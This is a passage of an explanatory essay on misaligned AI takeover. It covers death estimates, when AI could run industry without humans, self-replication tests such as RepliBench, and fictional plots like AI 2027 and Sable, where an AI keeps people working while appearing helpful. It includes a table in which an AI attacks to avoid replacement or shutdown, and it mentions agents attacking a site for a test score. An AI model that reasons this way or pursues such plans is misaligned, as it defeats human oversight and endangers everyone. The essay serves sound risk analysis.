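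His estimate of deaths from the takeover itself ranges from almost nobody to most of humanity. A weaker AI would probably kill more people, because it would have more trouble securing power without killing them. Failed attempts by earlier AI systems could add to the deaths. But an AI might spare people to keep its human allies during the transition. The 5% and 25% for this cause apply if industry has not already caused extinction.

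Together, these causes give roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds about 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to around 50%.

Estimates like these can change quickly. One commenter on Soares's essay gave three estimates at different times of the chance that a victorious AI would kill more than 99% of people: 50%, about a third and 20%. Christiano, who stressed how little an AI would lose by sparing humans, still thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions.

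### Why Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain

Greenblatt and Soares agree that an AI with no motive to keep people alive would kill them. They disagree mainly about whether it would have such a motive, which Greenblatt considers 85% likely. In a comment on Greenblatt's notes, a reader who accepted much of the reasoning put the chance at no more than 10–15%, arguing that developers who could make an AI care about real people would probably also have prevented the takeover.

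If the chance of a motive is 12% and the rest of Greenblatt's starting calculation stays the same, people survive industrial expansion in only about 10% of cases:

0.12 × 0.8 ≈ 10%.

Changing that one number brings the result close to Yudkowsky and Soares's position. They can't explain the remaining difference by arguing that an AI would have to give up a lot to spare people, because they expect one AI to win easily, and such an AI would give up very little. Their confidence therefore depends on almost every misaligned superintelligence having no motive to keep existing people alive, or having a motive too distorted to save them.

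Greenblatt and Soares also disagree about which outcomes count as death. Greenblatt does not count it as death if an AI scans someone's brain and runs it as software with that person's consent. Soares would not say that people had survived if the AI replaced them with an improved imitation, and he would count being killed and later restored by aliens as death. Someone could therefore agree with Soares about what would physically happen and still give a lower probability of extinction.

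The available evidence seems too weak to make it nearly certain that a victorious AI would kill everyone. Researchers do not know how training shapes an AI's deepest preferences, or how those preferences would change as it became more powerful, so it is hard to rule out that the AI would care slightly about people. But this uncertainty gives almost as little support to putting the chance that some people would be spared as high as 85%. Much of that figure depends on aliens, simulations or kindness that nobody has yet been able to measure.

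Greenblatt thinks most people should act much the same whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90%, since humanity would lose control of its future either way. One participant in the discussion with Soares objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. Warnings that death is nearly certain would mislead them if it is not.

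### Living under AI rule

If an AI spared humanity, people might keep most of the Earth, live in sealed habitats on a ruined planet, or continue only as software. Keeping the planet habitable would take more resources than keeping people alive, so an AI with only a weak reason to spare them might still destroy the forests and oceans. Soares has also considered an outcome in which people remain confined to the solar system with a permanently low level of technology, but he thinks it unlikely.

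*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its promises, because nobody could punish it for breaking them. It would therefore honor any terms it had offered during the war only if it valued keeping them, or valued what people had asked for.

The AI might also value humanity's continued existence without wanting 8 billion people. It could let everyone live out their lives but allow few births, or none. Soares points to horses, which survive today mostly because some people like having them around. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules in 1915. By 1960, after cars and tractors had replaced them, about 3 million were left.

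## What would AI systems need in order to survive without humans?

An AI that killed everyone would lose the people who run its power stations, repair its servers and make its chips. In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposed that AI systems count as self-sufficient if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. To do that, they would need chips to run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry.

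Cotra wanted a milestone that is directly relevant to extinction risk and clearer than AGI, a term so vague that people disagree about whether AGI already exists.

Whether an AI passes the test depends on what people have built as well as on how capable the AI is. An AI might be able to run power stations through robots, but it would fail the test if people still ran them and had built few robots. Cotra doubts that the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for would last more than a couple of years, because AI developers already automate as much of their own work as they can. She also expects a period in which nobody can tell whether AI is self-sufficient, because robots do most of the work and people do tasks that may or may not be essential.

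### Copying software

Evaluators already test whether AI systems can copy themselves to new computers. In 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that covers obtaining money and computing power, stealing a model's files, starting the model on other machines and keeping it running there. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could do many of the separate steps, but models struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. Newer models are much more capable.

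A copied AI would be harder to switch off, but it would still run on a server that people owned, powered and repaired. To pass Cotra's test, AI systems would also have to build new servers, the chips inside them and the machines that make the chips.

### What the industry includes

Electricity would probably fail first. Most gas power stations receive their fuel by pipeline as they burn it, while coal stations store enough for weeks or months. Operators have to balance supply and demand minute by minute, and one uncorrected fault can black out a whole region. Data centres have backup generators, but usually only enough diesel for a few days. Solar panels need no fuel, but most feed a grid that needs operators.

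The buildings and machines would also need constant repair, which Cotra compares to how a living body maintains itself. Cooling pumps seize up, power supplies burn out and roofs leak. Robots would have to find each fault, fit the right part and eventually make more parts.

For a while, the AI systems could increase their numbers without new chips by making their software more efficient or training smaller models. After that, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto the wafers, and build buildings and power stations for the finished chips. The most advanced etching process uses lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to make. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers.

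Robots would do the physical work, so the AI systems would also need robot factories. Robots contain motors, batteries and magnets, which require copper, lithium and rare earth metals from mines on several continents. The AI systems would also need to know how to do all these jobs, and much of that knowledge exists only in the heads of skilled workers.

Cotra's test requires AI systems to grow as well as survive. To keep growing for centuries, they would have to replace materials that ran out, cope with heat and pollution from their own factories, protect themselves against geomagnetic storms, and invent technology far beyond what humans have. An AI that only wanted to outlive humanity could do so by replacing machines as fast as they failed, even if the population never grew.

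### Two forecasts

In 2026, Cotra defended her forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* against Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who runs the newsletter Understanding AI and has long written about robots and self-driving cars. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and in her January post she gives it some chance of arriving within five. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that AI will never become self-sufficient.

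They disagree less about how clever AI will be. Lee had written that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he expected a shortage of robot bodies for it to operate.

Lee argues from experience that machines in the physical world spread more slowly than people expect. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but most places still have no delivery robots. He suspects that the robots needed more maintenance than he had realised and earned too little money.

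Self-driving cars developed in a similar way. About ten years ago, software from Waymo, Google's sister company, could already handle 99% of situations, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Waymo now has cars that work without drivers, but Lee expects that building enough of them to replace most taxis will take years more.

These examples are good evidence about how long it takes for a promising machine to become common, but weaker evidence about a world in which AI systems do the engineering. Cotra's forecast assumes large gains in AI systems' general intelligence during the same ten years, and systems that capable might find and fix a robot's faults much faster than Starship's staff could.

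### Hands, durability and numbers

Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because their software is bad. If so, better software could make existing robots useful almost at once. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough.

He is especially doubtful about hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a human hand feels, so they cannot collect the data a robot would need to learn from. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the common reply that robots might make up for poor touch with other sensors, just as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to compensate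 for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

Lee accepts that robots' poor hands might not matter much if the robots were cheap and reliable, since people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs. He considers durability a bigger problem. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and can heal a cut finger.

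Durability would matter even more once robots had to repair each other. Suppose a robot works for seven days before it breaks, and fixing it takes two days of another robot's time. Repairs would then take 2/7, or 29%, of all the work robots do, not counting the work of making spare parts. If a robot lasted 200 days between repairs, the share would be 1%. If robots broke down after less than two days of work, they could not keep up with their own repairs.

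The two also disagree about how quickly companies could produce enough robots. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. Cotra asked whether people should extrapolate robot production, as they do for solar panels and batteries, if robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once mass production begins, but said nobody can predict in the same way when a machine will become reliable.

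Robots might also be tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Cotra thinks that a superintelligence in a data centre could direct laboratory work to produce them, and that nobody can safely give this a very low probability. Lee replies that engineers can build aeroplanes but are nowhere near building a bird that lands on a branch. Machines with the abilities of living things might require a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

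### Humanoid robots in 2026

Production of humanoid robots has grown very quickly. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* reports that Chinese makers shipped 14,400 in all of 2025, about 80% of the world total. Another firm, International Data, counted nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* puts that market at $740 million, or about $30,000 a robot.

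If the last quarter of 2026 matches the third, companies will ship about 54,000 humanoids this year. The total ever made, including robots that have broken down, would pass 100 million in 2036 if annual shipments doubled every year, or around 2052 if they doubled every three years, which is closer to the long-run growth of solar power.

These robots do little of the work that AI systems would need. Counterpoint attributes most of the growth to shops, amusement parks and public transport, and describes industrial use as mainly experimental. At one Chinese factory that makes wheel bearings, about a dozen humanoids load parts into machines. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that in a year they ran for around 1,000 hours and produced over 60,000 parts. A full-time employee works about twice as many hours. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 seconds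 for a skilled worker and as little as 10 for a fixed robotic arm. It succeeds more than 98% of the time, but could still fail nearly 1,200 times in 60,000 parts.

The robots needed about 15,000 practice attempts before they could grip the parts steadily. According to the same article, humanoids are not expected to be able to weld, paint or assemble wiring in car factories for at least another eight years.

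Some recent demonstrations are closer to what an AI would need. At a Shanghai trade fair in September 2026, the Chinese company AgiBot showed a robot inserting optical modules, which connect servers by light, with millimetre accuracy. Robotic arms from another company, Flexiv, plugged memory cards and fans into running servers, and a factory in Shanghai already uses the arms to install memory cards. Machines like these could take over some data centre repairs well before any robot could build a data centre.

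Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments and prices now look more like Cotra's forecast than his. But he was thinking of robots that were also very reliable, and the factory's results are no evidence of reliability, since its machines ran for an average of less than 100 hours each.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

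Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind their machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong with other settings.

American engineers faced a small version of this problem with Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads. When the government wanted to make it again in the 2000s, few records and few experienced workers remained. The new batches did not work properly until engineers discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity whose importance nobody had understood. It took years to solve the problem for this one material.

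Cotra gives two reasons to think AI could overcome this obstacle. Companies would profit from automating the Taiwanese workers' tasks, so they would train AI systems to do them. Very capable systems could also learn unfamiliar jobs by reading, experimenting and doing the work badly at first.

Lee doubted that automating a chip factory would be especially profitable, since the machines already do most of the routine work and might not run faster without people. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, can't expand fast enough to meet demand, and chipmaking efforts in other countries are short of trained staff. Lee agreed that people would try to automate these tasks.

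The incentive is weaker further back in the supply chain. Collier pointed out that chips depend on thousands of other products, and few companies would pay to train an AI to make every valve and lubricant. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps. She compares this to language models, which learned programming, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because developers trained them on a broad range of text. Nobody has an equally broad collection of recorded physical work, so the comparison is some evidence for her forecast, but not strong evidence.

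An AI could avoid much of the problem by taking over the jobs while the people who understood them were still alive. It could ask them questions, watch them work and compare results over several years, whereas an AI that killed everyone first would have only the records.

### How many people would an AI still need?

AI might become almost self-sufficient long before it could do without people altogether. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. She wants someone to map the whole industry, work out how many of these people could die without affecting the AI systems, and track how that number changes.

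Lee expects it to fall slowly. For most tasks, a simple machine fixed to the factory floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, and it can do nearly all of the job if a person brings it the parts. So he thinks companies will automate 95% to 99% of many jobs and keep people for the rest.

If AI production takes 30 million workers today and machines took over 99% of every job, the remaining work would be enough for 300,000 people. More people than that would be needed, because the work is spread across many places. Someone who has to be at a mine in Chile when a machine jams can't also be repairing cables in a crawl space on another continent.

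Cotra asked whether a thousand unskilled people might be enough if they wore cameras and earpieces and an AI told them exactly what to do. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, though he was unsure of the figure. But he thought an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace people, if people were willing to obey.

He hopes they would not be willing, but rulers have kept industries going with unwilling workers. In 1944 more than seven million foreign civilians and prisoners of war worked in Germany, and most were forced to. The German state needed a large system of guards, camps and punishments to make them work, and some workers still sabotaged what they made.

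An AI that needed tens of millions of people would have to rule or deceive whole countries, while one that needed only a few thousand could hire, threaten or recruit them. Cotra considers the stage when AI needs so few people especially important for judging the risk of a takeover. She also thinks AI systems might take over the world and stay firmly in control while still relying on people for essential physical work. The systems would have a strong reason to keep those people alive, at least until robots could replace them.

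### Living on salvage

Cotra's test requires industry that can already run without humans by the time they die. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued in online discussions that an AI could start with much less. He imagines that everyone suddenly dies, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip with its own solar panel and controls two robots. Whenever the robots find another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots also build more robots from salvaged parts to help with the search.

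Solar panels can work for 30 years, and Byrnes says chips can last for decades, especially if an AI keeps them cool and free of dust. He points out that students have built remotely controlled robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum a room and cook a meal. The AI would need a long time to make its own chips, but with no humans left, it wouldn't have to hurry.

Byrnes also thinks the AI could use a much simpler industry than the present one, which companies have designed to keep costs low. For example, it could draw chip circuits with electron beams instead of using ASML's lithography machines. Electron beams can draw finer details, and he believes the equipment is far easier to build, but it is too slow for any company to make ordinary chips with it at a profit. An AI could make up for the low speed by filling enormous warehouses with millions of these machines.

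Critics reply that the robots and panels would wear out first. Even a simplified chip industry is very complicated, and a robot made from old car parts would probably be less precise and reliable than the robots that built it. Each generation might be worse than the last, and the original robots might wear out building them. One critic expected power grids to fail within days and the AI's equipment to break down within weeks or months. He had overlooked that Byrnes's AI had its own solar panels, and then agreed that such an AI could rebuild, though slowly and with difficulty.

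The robots will multiply if each one builds, on average, more than one working replacement before it fails, and die out if each builds fewer than one. Suppose an AI starts with 1,000 robots, which last two years on average. If each takes three years to build another, the population shrinks at a rate of 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 a year, and only about 7 robots are left after 30 years. If each takes one year, the population doubles about every 17 months until parts run short. A modest difference in skill or durability could therefore decide whether the robots survive, and nobody knows whether an AI's robots could replace themselves fast enough.

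Chips set a slower deadline, because the AI could not replace them until it had rebuilt much of the industry. If 10 million chips fail at a constant rate and have a mean life of T years, the number left after t years is

10,000,000 × e^(−t/T).

| Mean life of a chip | Left after 10 years | Left after 30 years | Left after 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 1.9 million | 67,000 | 450 |
| 12 years | 4.3 million | 820,000 | 67,000 |
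| 20 years | 6.1 million | 2.2 million | 500,000 |

The calculation ignores the AI's need for electricity to run these chips, and that it might repair some of them or keep spares switched off. The middle row is a rough guess from experience. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported roughly 200 failures of processors or their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 chips. That is about 8% a year, or a mean life of 12 years if every failure was permanent. Many such faults are probably repairable, but these chips were fairly new and had not yet begun to wear out.

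How much the surviving chips could do depends on how many chips each capable AI needs. Byrnes expects a future AI to need about one chip per copy, so 67,000 chips could run 67,000 copies, each as capable as a very clever person. If each copy needed 10,000 chips, the same supply could run only six. Today's largest models run on groups of chips, though each group can serve many users at once.

Byrnes's argument makes it plausible that an AI could survive without a complete industry if it had plenty of working robots. The argument is much less convincing for an AI with only two robots, since a single accident could leave it with none. The AI's chances would also depend on how people died. A disease would leave houses, solar panels and data centres intact, but a nuclear war would destroy many of the machines the AI hoped to salvage. An AI that could safely wait would have good reason to let people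 build it a complete industry before attacking them.

### Keeping people at work until robots replace them

An AI that wanted to wait could use people to build the machines that would replace them. *The industrial explosion*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes how this might happen even if nobody intends any harm. In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Good instructions might make manual workers twice as productive, better management might make firms three times as productive, and the number of manual workers might double as people who lost office jobs joined them. Together these changes could raise physical output about tenfold.

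In the second stage, robots can do all physical work, including making more robots, and Forethought estimates that their number would at first double in about a year. American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of two years, though skilled direction by AI might shorten this. Calculating how long a robot would take to earn the cost of making it also gives about a year. In the third stage, very small machines might double in days or weeks. The one-year estimate assumes that robots can already do everything a human worker can, so it doesn't help predict when the second stage would begin.

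AI 2027, the scenario that Buterin criticised, describes a similar course of events. In 2028 the American and Chinese governments, each afraid of the other's weapons, set up special economic zones where AI systems plan the factories. Displaced workers move there for high wages, and the AI systems direct every detail of their work through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the factories make a million robots a month. In 2029 people realise that they are obsolete, but most live comfortably on a generous public income. In mid-2030, when the AI no longer needs people's work and they are in the way of its factories, it kills them with biological weapons and uses drones to kill the survivors.

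In the scenario, the AI no longer needs people when it attacks, because its industry can already run without them. The speed of the buildup is harder to believe. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories around the world installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, so a million a month would be more than 20 times that rate. The scenario compares the effort to the conversion of factories in the Second World War, when American production of military aircraft rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944. That sixteenfold increase took four years. The scenario explains its faster pace by having superintelligent systems design the robots and manage the work.

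In Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable keeps people working by making them ill. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Sable steals a copy of its own files and spreads secretly around the world. It fears that people will build a rival AI but still depends on their infrastructure, so it looks for a way to weaken humanity while choosing whom to save.

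Sable designs a virus that feels like a mild cold and causes up to twelve kinds of cancer about a month later. The only treatments that work are personalised ones that AI has to design, so people devote every available chip to running a version of Sable. A tenth of humanity dies within six months. The shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation, and factories start making humanoid robots to replace the dead. For a time, a shrinking human population runs the world's infrastructure alongside the machines. Sable later redesigns itself into a superintelligence and develops microscopic machines that can copy themselves. It then needs neither people nor the robots, and everyone dies, either because Sable kills them or because its industry overheats the planet.

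This plan is riskier for the AI than the one in AI 2027. Covid-19 killed well under 1% of humanity, but the disruption still contributed to a worldwide chip shortage. A disease that killed a tenth of all people might stop chip production before there were enough robots to restart it. Sable could reduce this risk by treating engineers and power station workers first, but it would have to know in advance which of millions of workers were essential.

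In both stories, people could stop the AI while it still needs their labour, but they don't know they have a reason to. They see an economic boom in one and a medical emergency in the other, and the AI seems helpful in both.

On the book's website, *Why did you pick this setup?* sketches an alternative to the Sable story, with no plague and no sudden breakthrough. AI gradually takes on more of the economy's work and people patch problems as they arise, until one day AI systems could cut humans out by acting together. In that version, people build the self-sufficient industry themselves for ordinary commercial reasons, as Cotra expects.

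## Could an AI that still depends on humans destroy both sides?

An AI that still depended on human labour could make humanity lose a war without winning it. Jeffrey Heninger makes this point in an essay for the research group AI Impacts, where he discusses Yudkowsky's image of everybody on Earth falling dead in the same second. If that happened to a society like today's, nobody would be left to maintain the AI. Heninger puts the life of an AI chip at five to seven years, so even an AI that somehow kept its electricity would eventually run out of working chips. He calls killing everyone under these conditions a potential murder-suicide rather than a route to lasting power.

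If Heninger is right, dependence also gives the AI a reason not to attack. An AI with long-term goals needs to keep running to achieve them, so it would want to keep the humans it depends on alive. *The AI Apocalypse Myth* concludes that only suicidal AI systems would wipe out humanity, and that they would have to fight both the humans and the AI systems that preferred to exist.

### Objections to Heninger's argument

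A very capable AI might work out how to do every job itself once people were gone, but Heninger argues that it could not be sure of this without trying. Robots with hands as good as a person's would reduce the risk, but most people find it hard to learn a skilled trade even with such hands. An AI that killed everyone first would be risking its future on skills it had never used.

The AI could practise beforehand, but Heninger thinks people would notice. It is hard to tell whether a very intelligent system is lying about its goals, but much easier to tell whether it is running a chip factory or a power grid. He adds that people might even ask an AI to prove it could rebuild itself from nothing, for example by designing a spacecraft that copies itself, and that the request would be obviously dangerous.

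This reply has a weakness, because AI systems could practice without raising suspicion. Companies want AI to run factories and power grids, and they will pay for it to learn. People could watch AI systems approach self-sufficiency and be pleased with the results.

An AI could also persuade or force skilled people to work for it until it had learned their jobs. Heninger accepts this, but thinks it would be much harder than winning over a small, chosen group, since the people it needed would be spread around the world and might disagree about politics. That is a good objection if the AI has to recruit them into a secret conspiracy. But an AI that people trusted could leave them in their ordinary jobs, and few would have to know anything about its plans.

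Finally, the AI might not care whether it doomed itself. Heninger replies that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize the world's resources, which would weaken the usual argument for expecting it to kill everyone.

The essay appeared on the forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means transformative AI). One commenter agreed that current AI systems would be unlikely to survive without people, but expected a superintelligence to find ways around the problem. Another argued that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would already have made itself independent, or would at least foresee such an obvious mistake. A critic of the AI Impacts version complained that Heninger had never tried to solve the AI's problems from its position. If Steven Byrnes is right that an AI could run for decades on salvaged chips and solar panels, it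 could kill everyone without destroying itself.

These critics are convincing about a superintelligence, which would be unlikely to overlook its need for electricity. Heninger's argument matters more for weaker systems. A LessWrong commenter imagined an AI that could cause great harm but wasn't capable enough to avoid harming its own interests, and suspected that such a system might arrive sooner than one that could conquer humanity.

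### When would a dependent AI attack anyway?

Suppose an AI cares only about a long-term goal, which it can achieve only if it keeps running. It can attack now or wait until it no longer needs people. It will attack now if it thinks it is more likely to survive the attack than to succeed by waiting. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Chance of surviving an attack, as the AI sees it | Chance of success by waiting | Choice |
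|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is about to replace it | 2% | 30% | Wait |
| Its developers are about to replace it | 2% | 0.1% | Attack |
| Nobody is about to replace it, but it misjudges the 2% as 50% | 50% | 30% | Attack |
| Its developers are about to replace it, and it misjudges the 2% as 50% | 50% | 0.1% | Attack |

In the second row, the AI makes no mistake. It knows that an attack will almost certainly destroy it, but a 2% chance is still 20 times better than 0.1%. This AI gives no weight to the deaths of billions of people.

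**It expects to be shut down.** The value of waiting depends on how long the AI has to wait. If it needs ten years, and each year there is a chance *r* that somebody shuts it down, its chance of surviving is (1 − *r*)^10. A yearly risk of 11% gives about 31%, close to the first row. A risk of 32% gives about 2%, and a risk of 50% gives 0.1%. The AI in this example would therefore attack rather than wait if the yearly risk were above roughly a third.

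Companies now release new models every few months, so a model that cared about its own future would have little hope of running for ten years. But a retired model may not be deleted. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the files of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This would make waiting more attractive only if the model believed that somebody would one day run it again. Waiting would also be more attractive if the model expected its successor to have similar goals and carry on its work.

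Better methods of catching misaligned AI could lead a system to strike early, because it would have less to lose if it expected to be caught. But it would be weaker than if it had waited, so people would be more likely to stop it before it did much harm.

**It overrates its abilities.** An AI with a 2% chance if it attacks now and a 30% chance if it waits would attack now only if it overestimated the 2% by a factor of more than 15. That is a huge error, but nobody has ever run an economy without people, so the AI would have no experience to correct it. A LessWrong commenter noted that AI systems so far fail in very inhuman ways while being superhuman at some narrow tasks.

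The number of systems matters too. If 100 different AI systems each had a 1% chance of making this error, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would make it is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Most of the systems would have judged correctly, but one that misjudged would be enough to start an attack. A hundred copies of the same model would add much less risk than different models would, because the copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

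**It has only short-term goals.** Heninger is right that an AI with no long-term goals has less reason to conquer the world. But an AI that only wants to finish a task by Friday also has no reason to care whether the power fails next month, and it would do great harm if doing so helped it finish. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for a test score, which is evidence that a short-term aim can lead to an attack, though that attack was very small compared with a war.

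People might also give an AI a goal that is incompatible with its own survival. In 2023 an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT, a program based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and told it to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons, posted threats on Twitter and achieved nothing. The prospect of the AI losing its power supply might not deter a far more capable system that obeyed such an order, or a group of people who wanted humanity to die.

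**The AI does not intend the collapse.** The LessWrong commenter compares this case to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. He imagines a successor to ChaosGPT that acts out the part of an evil AI without thinking through the consequences. It takes over a large share of the world's computers, communications and electricity, and does far more damage to society than it expected. Fear of its own destruction can't deter this AI, because it doesn't know it is taking that risk.

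An AI that overrated itself, or failed to foresee a collapse, might hold back if it understood how much it depended on people. But an AI that expected to be shut down might attack even if it understood this.

### Why destruction takes less than domination

A dependent AI might be able to wreck the world even if it were far too weak to rule it. Sotala calls this a major strategic advantage and sets the threshold at ten million deaths, which is only one person in 800. Covid-19 killed more people than that within two years, by the World Health Organization's estimate, and most of the world's industry kept running.

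According to *Decisive strategic advantage*, a decisive advantage may require an AI to be safe from all existing and future attacks. An AI that only causes destruction has to succeed just once and needs no plan for what happens afterward. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly argues that an AI could kill everyone and itself without any robots, but would need machines that work independently of people to rule a world without them.

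In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala points out that great destruction does not require great intelligence, since anyone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. How much skill an AI would need in a field such as cyberwarfare depends on the defences, so the same ability that could devastate a badly protected world might achieve little in a well protected one. Sotala argues that dangerous capabilities could emerge anywhere between today's narrower systems and full superintelligence.

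One of his scenarios, "the wars of the desperate AIs", combines this low threshold with the reasoning in the second row of the table. In it, many developers build misaligned systems that are not yet enormously capable. These systems attack early because they fear stronger rivals, and several do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Sotala adds that one such disaster could weaken institutions and make it harder for governments to cooperate, so the next AI to escape control could do even more harm.

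Ten million deaths is far fewer than eight billion, and RAND found that extinction would be extremely hard to cause, even for an AI that wanted it and controlled many weapons. A major strategic advantage is therefore enough to start a collapse but not to determine how it would end.

### How a collapse might unfold

Axios lists a massive cyberattack that cripples infrastructure among the ways a rogue AI might harm humanity. Suppose such an attack, or a failure of AI systems that people had put in charge, shut down power grids in many countries at once. Engineers can often restart an undamaged grid quickly. After the blackout of April 2025, Spain and Portugal had restored nearly all their supply by the next morning. A collapse would begin only if the power stayed off, because equipment had broken, the AI kept interfering, or the people who could repair the grid were dead or busy keeping their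 families alive.

Without electricity, most water pumps, refrigerators, fuel pumps and payment systems would stop. Much of the world's trade would stop too, because ports and shipping companies need fuel, communications and a way to pay. The world normally stores about four months' worth of grain, but a few countries hold most of it, and somebody would have to move it to the people who needed it.

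Later harvests would be smaller. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) estimates that a worldwide loss of electrical infrastructure would reduce yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat by 15–37% in the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, and by 35–48% once those ran out. Some parts of Europe and the Americas could lose up to 75%. Most African countries would lose much less, because their farmers use fewer industrial products.

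This would probably cause the worst famine in history, but not extinction. More than a third of the calories in the world's crops go to feed animals, so half the present harvest could support billions of people if they could transport the crops and ate them instead of feeding them to animals. The number of deaths would depend heavily on whether lorries, ships and governments still worked.

When the data centres failed would depend on who controlled the remaining electricity. A centre that relied on the public grid would stop within days, when its backup fuel ran out. An AI that had taken over power stations might keep its own centres running while cities went dark. But during the famine, technicians would leave to look for food, and deliveries of fuel and spare parts would stop. No new chips would arrive, because the trade in materials needed to make them would have ended. In the LessWrong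 commenter's version, the AI realises that it needs maintenance and tries to call the right people, but the phones don't work and nobody is there to answer.

The machines would usually stop working well before the famine had killed all its victims. Data centres need a constant supply of electricity, but people can live without it, as nearly everyone did before the twentieth century. An AI that depends on humans might therefore shut down before it could carry out the follow-up attacks that Vermeer argues in Scientific American would be needed for full extinction.

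A collapse might also come without any attack. *The Silicon Leash*, a post on dnhkng's personal blog, suggests that AI could put so many office workers out of work that demand for goods, including electronics, would fall sharply. Chip factories need to run at about 70% of capacity to break even, so many of them would close. The post projects that the yearly spending that supports chip makers will fall from about $650 billion in 2024 to $334 billion in 2035, barely above the $300 billion needed to keep factories open.

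That projection cuts company spending of $350–400 billion by 40%, or about $150 billion, which leaves $200–250 billion, but its final total includes only $150 billion of company spending. Unless companies made further cuts that the post doesn't mention, the total would be about $410 billion, well above the minimum. AI companies have also bought so many chips that the chip industry has been growing. The post makes a better point about smaller suppliers. A firm that sells chemicals to chip factories may also need customers in the car and electronics industries, and if it closed, qualifying a new supplier could take two or three years.

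### Three ways it could end

| Ending | What it would require | Technological life |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction followed by machine failure | Something that kills people in every refuge, and an AI that cannot rebuild from salvage | Ends |
| Survivors without industry | Communities that can feed themselves and have children, but cannot rebuild industry | Continues at a low level |
| Recovery | Enough people, knowledge, materials and time to rebuild industry | Continues |

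For both sides to be destroyed, the attack would have to kill everyone before the AI stopped working, or keep killing afterward until no one was left. An engineered disease might keep killing after the AI stopped, as might the powerful greenhouse gases that worried RAND. A power failure alone would not kill everyone, because many people already live with little or no electricity. The AI would also have to be wrong about surviving, or not care. If its robots managed to repair themselves and rebuild a chip industry, the AI would eventually win.

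The second ending would leave people who could farm, build houses and work metal, so technological life would not be extinct unless they later died out. This ending might still count as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers more than extinction. The Oxford philosopher Bales (2025) cites Toby Ord's example of a collapse of civilisation from which humanity cannot recover.

It might take centuries to tell a lasting collapse from a slow recovery. Greece lost writing after its palaces fell around 1200 BC, and did not regain it for about four hundred years. Survivors of a modern collapse would have books, tools and huge amounts of scrap metal, but they would lack the easily extracted coal and oil that earlier generations burned. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that people would return to it if they lost it. Industrialisation happened only once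 and then spread, so nobody knows how likely it would be to happen again.

Survivors would have a long time to try. Suppose they have a chance *R* of rebuilding industry in any given year and a chance *E* of dying out. The probability that they rebuild first is about

*R* / (*R* + *E*).

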